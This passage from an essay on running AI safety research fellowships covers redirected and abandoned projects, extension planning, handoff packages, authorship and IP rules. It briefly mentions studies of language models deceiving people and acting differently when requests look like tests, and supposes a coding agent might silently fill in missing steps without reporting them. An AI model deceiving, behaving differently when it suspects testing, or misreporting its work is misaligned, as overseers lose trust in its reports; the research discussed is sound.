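A programme could also compare the fellows it only just accepted for an extension with those it only just turned down, who should be similar in most other ways. However, few fellows are near the line. A cohort of 100 produces about 20 rejections, so perhaps ten fellows on each side are close enough to compare. With a publication rate around 65%, the standard error of the difference between two groups of ten is 21 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Three cohorts a year for two years would give 60 fellows on each side and a standard error of about nine points, enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. Some rejected fellows would also find funding elsewhere and continue, which would make the extension look less useful than it is.

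### Projects that change direction

The closest thing to a count of redirected projects is a 2022 comment by the program coordinator of AI Safety Camp under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Mentors had chosen the research problems for the edition then under way, but half or more of the teams ended up exploring angles the mentors hadn't planned. The coordinator called progress mixed. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience, and another three were somewhat or very positive.

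That rate is high, but it makes sense for a remote program with busy mentors. Steiner's interviews with people from earlier editions showed that the team made the decisions unless a mentor put in a lot of hours. A full-time fellow who meets the mentor every week is less likely to drift and has more chances to change direction on purpose.

The next year's teams described some of these changes in summaries published by AI Safety Camp (2023). One team had planned to study variations on an algorithm that limits how hard an AI system pursues its goal, but spent most of its time discussing the theory of goals and agents and published a post on that. The lead of a second team had tried, just before the camp, to make a language model more rational by rewarding it for winning debates against itself. His team tested the assumptions behind this proposal and found fundamental problems with it. The lead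 of a third team fell ill at the start, and the eleven participants carried on with six smaller projects.

Fourteen teams took part in AI Safety Camp, which wrote at the end that most were continuing their work. Three of the fourteen projects (21%) ran into trouble or changed direction, but that figure should be treated as a minimum. Teams write their project summaries for readers who may include funders and employers, and a team that swapped a hard question for an easier one has no reason to mention it.

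A team that changes direction may later return to its original subject. In the AI Safety Camp (2025) summaries, the team that switched from AI control to a small study of detecting deception came back to control at the end. It began building a new control experiment and won some free GPU time.

Programs already collect the documents needed to count how many projects change. SPAR requires a midterm and a final report from every project, and MATS collects a research plan mid-term and a poster at the end. Someone could read each pair and note whether the question stayed the same, became narrower or was replaced. At ten minutes a pair, reading the reports from SPAR's 137 spring 2026 projects would take about 23 hours. The count would miss changes made before the midterm, when most probably happen.

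### Projects that stop

The number of projects fellows drop depends on whether the count includes ideas they abandon before settling on one. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes three fellows in John Wentworth's stream who gave up on their method for defining intuitive concepts, and soon afterward on building a better version of information theory, the mathematics of measuring information. They dropped the second idea when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, asked for a concrete example of how it would help and they didn't have one. They then settled on studying what reinforcement learning changes inside a language model.

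The group dropped two of its three ideas by the end of week three and none after that. Such early drops are expected and take little time. If a one-week pilot has a 30% chance of showing a signal, seven in ten ideas should end there. A useful count of dropped projects would therefore start once the fellow and mentor have committed to a question.

The same fellows stayed with their first idea as long as they did partly because Wentworth had told them it was the best he'd heard yet. They later worked out that it was among the first he had looked at in that cohort, and that the others were even worse. A mentor who ranks a project against other fellows' ideas should probably say so.

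Fellows lose more when a project stops later. A former software engineer describes one such case in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. He joined a MATS stream led by Owain Evans, whose projects weren't quite ready when the fellows arrived. While they waited, he and another fellow tested whether telling GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deceiving people. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish because he worried that the finding could help make models more capable. The engineer disagreed but accepted the decision, and says he became less willing to push his own ideas. He doesn't think he got much done that term.

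This project would count as producing nothing if measured by publications, although the experiment worked. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, later demonstrated an improved version at a government summit on AI safety. A mentor who might object to publishing work on a topic should say so before the fellow runs the experiment, especially if the fellow needs a paper.

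The same man then moved into interpretability and accepted six months of funding for a project. Before he started, he took part in Nanda's two-week research sprint and gave up a few days into the second week. He concluded that the work didn't suit him, but he had already accepted the funding. He struggled to put in the hours until he and his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, changed the arrangement so that Bloom did the analysis and he took over small engineering jobs that Bloom would otherwise have done. He describes the resulting post as almost entirely Bloom's analysis, with many figures of his own.

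A MATS extension can cause the same problem, though his funding wasn't one. A fellow who has promised to spend six more months on a question will find it harder to admit in month two that the question was a mistake. MATS lets fellows choose their direction, which should help as long as they know they won't lose their place by changing it.

Other projects stop at one step. One 2025 camp team was studying the errors of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. It "got stuck" while training a more complicated version of the tool, and its other experiments on the errors were inconclusive. In AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, the team suggests a specific next experiment. It also got clear results from a second project, on whether models plan their answers ahead. The second project was a good safeguard for a team of seven, but a fellow working alone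 on two projects would be more likely to finish neither.

Arb Research assessed the camp mainly by counting the people who became AI safety researchers, so its report doesn't show how common this is. Arb reports that teams completed dozens of projects, but not how many they began. Very few of the participants it surveyed described bad experiences, and those who did were frustrated by how their project turned out or how the team was organized. Only 24 people replied, and participants whose project fell apart may have been less willing to respond.

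It is particularly hard to tell whether an interpretability project has finished or just stopped. Lee Sharkey tells applicants to his MATS stream that projects in this field, as in art, are "never finished, only abandoned." A researcher who has explained one part of a neural network can always go on to the next part, or ask whether the explanation holds for a larger model, so somebody has to decide when the work is good enough.

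According to MATS, Sharkey looks for conscientiousness in applicants, meaning how likely they are to bring a project to a "completed-enough" state. He also considers scientific background, mathematics, engineering and interest in safety, and he says the list isn't a score sheet. A fellow with the technical skill to get an interesting result still has to repeat the runs that crashed, check the awkward cases and write it all down, usually when another question has started to look more exciting.

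On Sharkey's view, every interpretability project would count as dropped. It would be more informative to record whether the fellow left something another person could use, such as a written result, a dataset or a clear account of why the idea failed. By that standard the debate team did well, even though it didn't keep to its proposal.

### Can a mentor plan on an extension?

Because about 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension, a fellow might plan one project to span the main program and the extension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellow can finish a small project in the main program, worth one modest paper, and would add a second paper of the same value during an extension. A large project needs both periods and is worth three modest papers if finished, but nothing if the fellow has to stop halfway. With an 80% chance of an extension, starting with the small project is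 worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 papers on average, and the large project is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

So a mentor who cares only about the average should choose the large project. But one fellow in five would leave with half a project and nothing to show when looking for a job. The mentor would hardly notice that loss because they have other fellows and papers.

The calculation also assumes a fixed chance of an extension, but the choice of project affects that chance. Reviewers judge the work from the main program, and a fellow halfway through a large project may have little to put on the poster. If that lowers the fellow's chance of an extension below 60%, the small project is better even on average. Experienced fellows with an enthusiastic mentor may be well above 60%, while a first-time researcher with a difficult question could easily be below it.

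A project in two stages avoids most of the risk. The fellow who is studying how models respond to apparent tests could use the main program to measure refusal rates on two models and publish a blog post. In an extension, the fellow could use the same requests to study whether a model's internal activity shows that it suspects a test. Suppose the blog post is worth one modest paper and the whole project is worth 2.7, a little less than the large project because the fellow had to stop and write up the first stage. The average is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.36, almost the same as for the large project, and a fellow who gets no extension still has a published blog post.

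The fellow has to choose a project before learning whether they will get an extension. The extension starts about two weeks after the main program ends, and when Rocket and colleagues wrote up the winter 2023-24 cohort, two applicants still had no answer. In the ten-week plan described earlier, the fellow starts the last new experiment in week seven, so the plan up to that point has to assume there will be no extension. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027 still describes the extension as a possibility for "select fellows."

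Some fellows can't stay for an extension even if MATS accepts them. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 48% were studying for a degree, and some of the 13 who didn't apply to extend may have had to go back to university. MATS allows people to do the extension remotely, which helps fellows who have to move away but doesn't reduce their coursework. A mentor can ask in the first week whether the fellow would be free after the program, and for how long.

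Mentors outside MATS can count on much less support for continuing a project. AI Safety Camp teams that want to continue must raise their own money. Arb Research reports that follow-on projects raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants, and that the median funded project began with $20,000. Arb also estimates that supporting an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. At that rate, the median grant would pay one person for three months, or a team of five for less than three weeks. Many teams got no funding, so their members could only continue in their spare time. This is a reason for camp leads to choose projects that their teams can finish by the closing weekend.

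## How is unfinished work handed on?

When a term ends before the project does, the fellow may have to hand off the code, data, results and open questions to someone else. How much is lost depends mostly on who, if anyone, continues the project. The same fellow may carry on with less help, the mentor's team or a later fellow may take over, or the work may stop.

### When the same people carry on

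Unfinished work doesn't need to be handed on when the original team continues it, as AI Safety Camp teams often do. AI Safety Camp reported that most of the six teams in one edition planned to continue after their final weekend, as did most of the fourteen teams in 2023. Some probably stopped soon afterwards, but three of the four people who studied goal-directed behavior at the fourth camp stayed together and published a series of posts. In a comment on the camp's fundraising post, a former participant also mentions Long-Term Future Fund grants for a project that AI Safety Camp says began there.

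A team like this remembers its own failed experiments, so its main losses are outside help and computing accounts. Neuromatch's *Publication and Presentation Policy* (2026) describes these losses for one of the organization's research programs. Mentors are paid only until the program ends, and any help after that is voluntary. Subscriptions to Colab Pro, a Google service for running code on rented GPUs, also expire, and Neuromatch can't renew them.

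MATS fellows who get an extension keep their funding but see less of their mentors, and MATS expects them to work "with high autonomy". In its study of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that about 45% of the fellows worked remotely, so many also no longer worked beside colleagues. A fellow can ask in week eight who will answer questions between meetings with the mentor. It's also worth copying everything out of any account that the program pays for.

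*Ten simple rules for successfully hosting an intern* (Briedis, Chen and Markel, 2019) mentions an intern at the software company Dassault Systèmes who returned to continue a task from the previous summer. After nine months away, most people would need the same notes as a stranger.

### When the mentor's team takes over, or nobody does

A mentor's team keeps any internal models and code that the project used, while the fellow usually loses access on the last day. But the team loses the fellow's memory of what went wrong, and sometimes the fellow's files. *Project code handoff checks*, from the Lieber Institute, a brain research institute, helps prevent the loss of files by checking whether the code is on the institute's own account, whether colleagues can change the data files as well as read them, and whether the departing person has saved every change to the shared copy.

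Fellows in the Anthropic program have less to lose, since they mostly work with public tools. When Anthropic announced the program, it said fellows would not officially be its employees.

If the project depends on an internal model, the fellow should finish every run that needs it before the final draft, and repeat the main result on an open model if possible. Otherwise a reviewer may ask for one more experiment that the fellow can no longer run.

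Jay Lofstead, who supervises twelve-week internships at Sandia National Laboratories, reports in *Effectively Integrating Interns Into Research Teams* that every student he has paid produced a peer-reviewed publication from the work. They also left code, scripts and documentation that he later built on. These results are unusually good, but they are self-reported and cover only four undergraduates and more than six graduate students. His method is easy to copy. Students learn at the start that they'll write a report, keep notes throughout in a shared document that records every change, and spend the last week or slightly more finishing the report.

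Often nobody continues a project, more likely for lack of time than because the mentor has lost interest. MATS reported that in summer 2023, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the fellow continuing at 7 out of 10 or more for 94% of fellows. At the database company MongoDB, the chief technology officer reviewed intern projects before the summer and cut those that staff wouldn't be available to maintain afterwards, according to emptysqua.re's *Embed Interns in Teams*.

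That rule makes sense for software tools, which stop working without maintenance, but it would be too strict for research, because a written result is still useful when nobody maintains the code. A mentor with no one to continue a project can choose a question that the fellow can answer in a post, and the fellow can turn the remaining work into small tasks for strangers. Public Lab, an environmental science group that hosts paid newcomers to open-source software, gives its participants similar advice. Their final evaluation also considers whether they have left their work understandable to others.

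### The missed connection at MATS

A later fellow loses the most, because they may not know that the earlier work exists or whom to ask about it. In one such case, described in the spring 2024 study, new fellows were extending a previous fellow's research, but at first nobody had put them in touch with that person. MATS thinks an early conversation about the previous work could have saved them several weeks.

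MATS doesn't explain how it arrived at that estimate, but it is believable. If the new fellows took three weeks to rediscover what the earlier fellow knew, they spent 30% of a ten-week term doing so, and an hour's call might have saved most of that time.

MATS thought it could make such introductions when the same research manager had looked after both projects and would remember the earlier one. Doing this across whole cohorts seemed difficult because staff would need a system for tracking current and past projects in detail, which MATS had not built. MATS also expected mentors to point fellows to relevant work by alumni or other researchers.

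Mentors are a weak safeguard here, because a mentor who is new to MATS can't know what another stream did two years earlier. The program's growth has probably made the problem worse.

Language models have made a simple version of the tracking system easy to build. If each of the 631 alumni described their project in three sentences, or about 60 words, the descriptions would total roughly 38,000 words. A model could compare a new question with all of them at once and suggest two or three people to contact. MATS could keep the list private to protect unpublished ideas and have a research manager send the introductions.

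The comparison would have to happen in the first week or two. MATS collects research plans only around the middle of the term, and by then the fellow may already have lost several weeks.

For the winter 2024-25 cohort, Anthropic researchers set up a shared GitHub organization so that the fellows they mentored could find and reuse each other's code. This helps later fellows find the code that worked, but they would still need to know what had failed.

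### What to hand over

A good handoff package has five parts. The examples below use the ten-week project on whether models refuse harmful requests more often when the requests look like tests.

The first part is code that reproduces the main figure with one command. The command should read saved answers rather than run the models again. Rerunning all three would cost $450 at the earlier prices, and a company may have changed or withdrawn a model by then. *Project Handoff*, from Rashid Lab, a research group that works partly with medical data, has one command for the full analysis and another for a quick test. The code also needs a file listing the exact version of every software package, since MATS's extension fellows had trouble keeping versions consistent across a team.

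Rashid Lab tells the successor to first try reproducing everything without help and to write down any unclear steps. If there is no successor yet, another fellow can do this in an hour or two. A coding agent could also try it on a clean machine, but it might fill in missing steps without reporting them, so it should list every change it makes.

The data and any *checkpoints* (saved copies of a trained model) come next. Lofstead's rule is to keep large files in central, versioned storage that others besides the student can open. This rules out a drive on the fellow's personal cloud account.

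At about four characters per token, the example project's 20,000 answers per model take up around 40 megabytes, which is small enough to store with the code. A full copy of a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters takes about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 36 training runs would fill a terabyte. The fellow could keep the checkpoints behind the published figures and, for the other runs, only the training data and settings. Any of the other checkpoints could then be recovered with a rerun, at the earlier estimate of $21.

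File names matter more after the person who chose them has left. *Research Practice Guidelines* (2026), a guide for new students in a lab studying human and machine reasoning, suggests putting the model, the main settings, the date and a short description in each name. It warns against names like "data.csv." Harvard FAS Informatics' *Onboarding Offboarding* (2025) recommends making raw data read-only so nobody overwrites it by accident.

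The third part, and the easiest to lose, is a log of what the fellow tried and what failed. *Research Practice Guidelines* asks students to save every result that cost money and to record where a model breaks down, yet it lets them keep failed models and exploratory analyses in a folder on their own computer. That keeps the shared code tidy, but fellows take the folder with them when they leave.

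A log entry needs only a few lines. For example, a fellow might write that on October 8 the hint seemed to raise refusals by nine points when the scoring model was given the full request, but by four when it was given only the answer. The fellow should add a guess at the cause and how sure they are. Without the cause, a successor can't tell whether the idea doesn't work or the experiment had a bug.

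The fourth part is a list of open questions in order of importance. Rashid Lab asks people who leave a project unfinished to document exactly where they stopped, what remains and which parts are urgent. "Try more models" is too vague to help, but a new fellow could start that afternoon on "Test whether made-up company names have the same effect as the explicit hint, using the 500 requests already in the repository, at about $75 per model."

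The last part is an agreement about authorship. Labs disagree about how much credit someone who leaves early has earned. Randorithms' *Working with undergrads* (2022), by a mentor of undergraduates, makes students co-authors of any paper that uses their code, ideas, results or writing. Neuromatch lists people who contributed early but didn't finish as an example of contributors who don't qualify for authorship, and asks the rest of the team to thank them by name. *Research Practice Guidelines* asks whether the paper would have been meaningfully different without the person.

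The Randorithms rule seems fairest for fellowships, because a fellow usually has to leave when the program ends. But the fellow may still not be first author. The same policy usually puts a graduate-student mentor first, since the mentor will probably write or rewrite the submission. The order can also change under *Research Practice Guidelines* if the first leader steps back before a later submission, and a supervisor who says a student could be first author is stating an intention, not making a promise.

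A fellow who needs the paper for job applications should get a written agreement, three or four sentences long, on who will be first author if the mentor submits the draft largely unchanged, and who will be if a successor reruns most of the experiments. It should also cover who answers the reviewers, and when the fellow may post the results alone if nobody submits them. Dementia Researcher's *Seven tips for a graceful lab exit* warns of "unpleasant surprises," such as learning that the supervisor plans to continue a project you thought was yours.

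### When to start each part

Rashid Lab starts the handover four weeks before a person leaves. It chooses a successor first, then updates the documents, holds joint working sessions, and lets the successor lead in the final week. The departing person answers questions for two weeks after leaving.

Those sessions take four to seven hours in total, and the fellow in the example has only eight project hours in week ten. On November 6, four weeks before the end, the fellow also won't know whether they have an extension. The package has to work for a successor nobody has named yet, and most of it has to exist before the last week.

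| Part | Start | Ready | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code and storage | Week 1 | Week 2 | The mentor can open and change the files |
| Log of runs and failures | Week 2, first experiment | Last day | Each dropped idea has a reason |
| One-command figure | Week 2, first graph | Week 7 | Another fellow runs it in week 8 |
| Authorship agreement | Week 3, decision to continue | Week 8, with the draft | Everyone has agreed in writing |
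| Open questions in order | Week 6, first writing | Week 9 | Each has a first experiment and a cost |
| Call with the successor | When there is one | Within two weeks of leaving | The successor has made the figure alone |

Most of the handover package is work the fellow should do anyway. Suppose the extra work takes ten minutes a day on the log for seven weeks, plus about ten hours on everything else, or 16 hours in total. If the package saves a successor three weeks, or 120 hours, it is worth making whenever the chance of a successor is above 13%. However, the time saved is somebody else's, so few fellows will make the package unless the program or mentor asks.

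Programs could ask for it when fellows leave. Berkeley Lab's *Check-out* has mentors confirm on a form that research interns have returned keys, equipment and lab notebooks. Interns also submit a final paper and poster. An AI safety program could add a line to such a form for the mentor to confirm that they ran the command and saw the figure.

A handoff document is easier to finish if it is written throughout the project than if it is started in week ten. Harvard Medical School's *RDM Knowledge Transfer File* is a template for departing researchers, but the school says labs can introduce it at the start of a project. The template covers who will continue the work, which data each of those people can open, where the unpublished data and code are, and whether any legal restrictions apply.

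### What a fellow may take away or publish

The rules for handing on unfinished work depend mainly on who employs the fellow. Company interns often sign away more rights than they expect. According to University of Oregon (2020), an agreement may require the intern to assign inventions to the company and give it a free license to anything of their own that they built into the work. An intern who brings a personal code library should list it as excluded before signing. The university also advises students to agree on a work plan beforehand and to seek a time limit on confidentiality based on how quickly the information will go out of date. In AI, that suggests a limit of months rather than years.

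Dartmouth's *Intellectual Property Guidelines for Graduate Students and Post-Docs* tells students to talk to both the company and their academic adviser in advance, so that they can continue their research and publish their theses. Briedis and colleagues put some of the duty on the host, who should tell applicants whether any of the work will be publishable.

Permission to release code can take longer than an intern has left. Google generally owns what people develop while they work there, and interns, like other engineers, need their manager's approval to release code. Because internships have inflexible end dates, Google's *Creating* tells interns to contact the open-source team as soon as they decide to release code. Google's *Releasing Code* describes how staff prepare the code for reviewers, run an automatic check, fix the warnings and seek approval before a release. Once the code is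 released under an open-source license, a former intern can keep using it on the same terms as anyone else.

Fellows in independent programs may also face company rules if their mentor works at a company. In the first week, they can ask which models, data and code they may still use after the last day, who has to approve a paper, and how long approval takes. If approval takes three weeks, the fellow in the example would have to submit the draft on November 13, a week before the full draft is scheduled to be ready, to have an answer by December 4.
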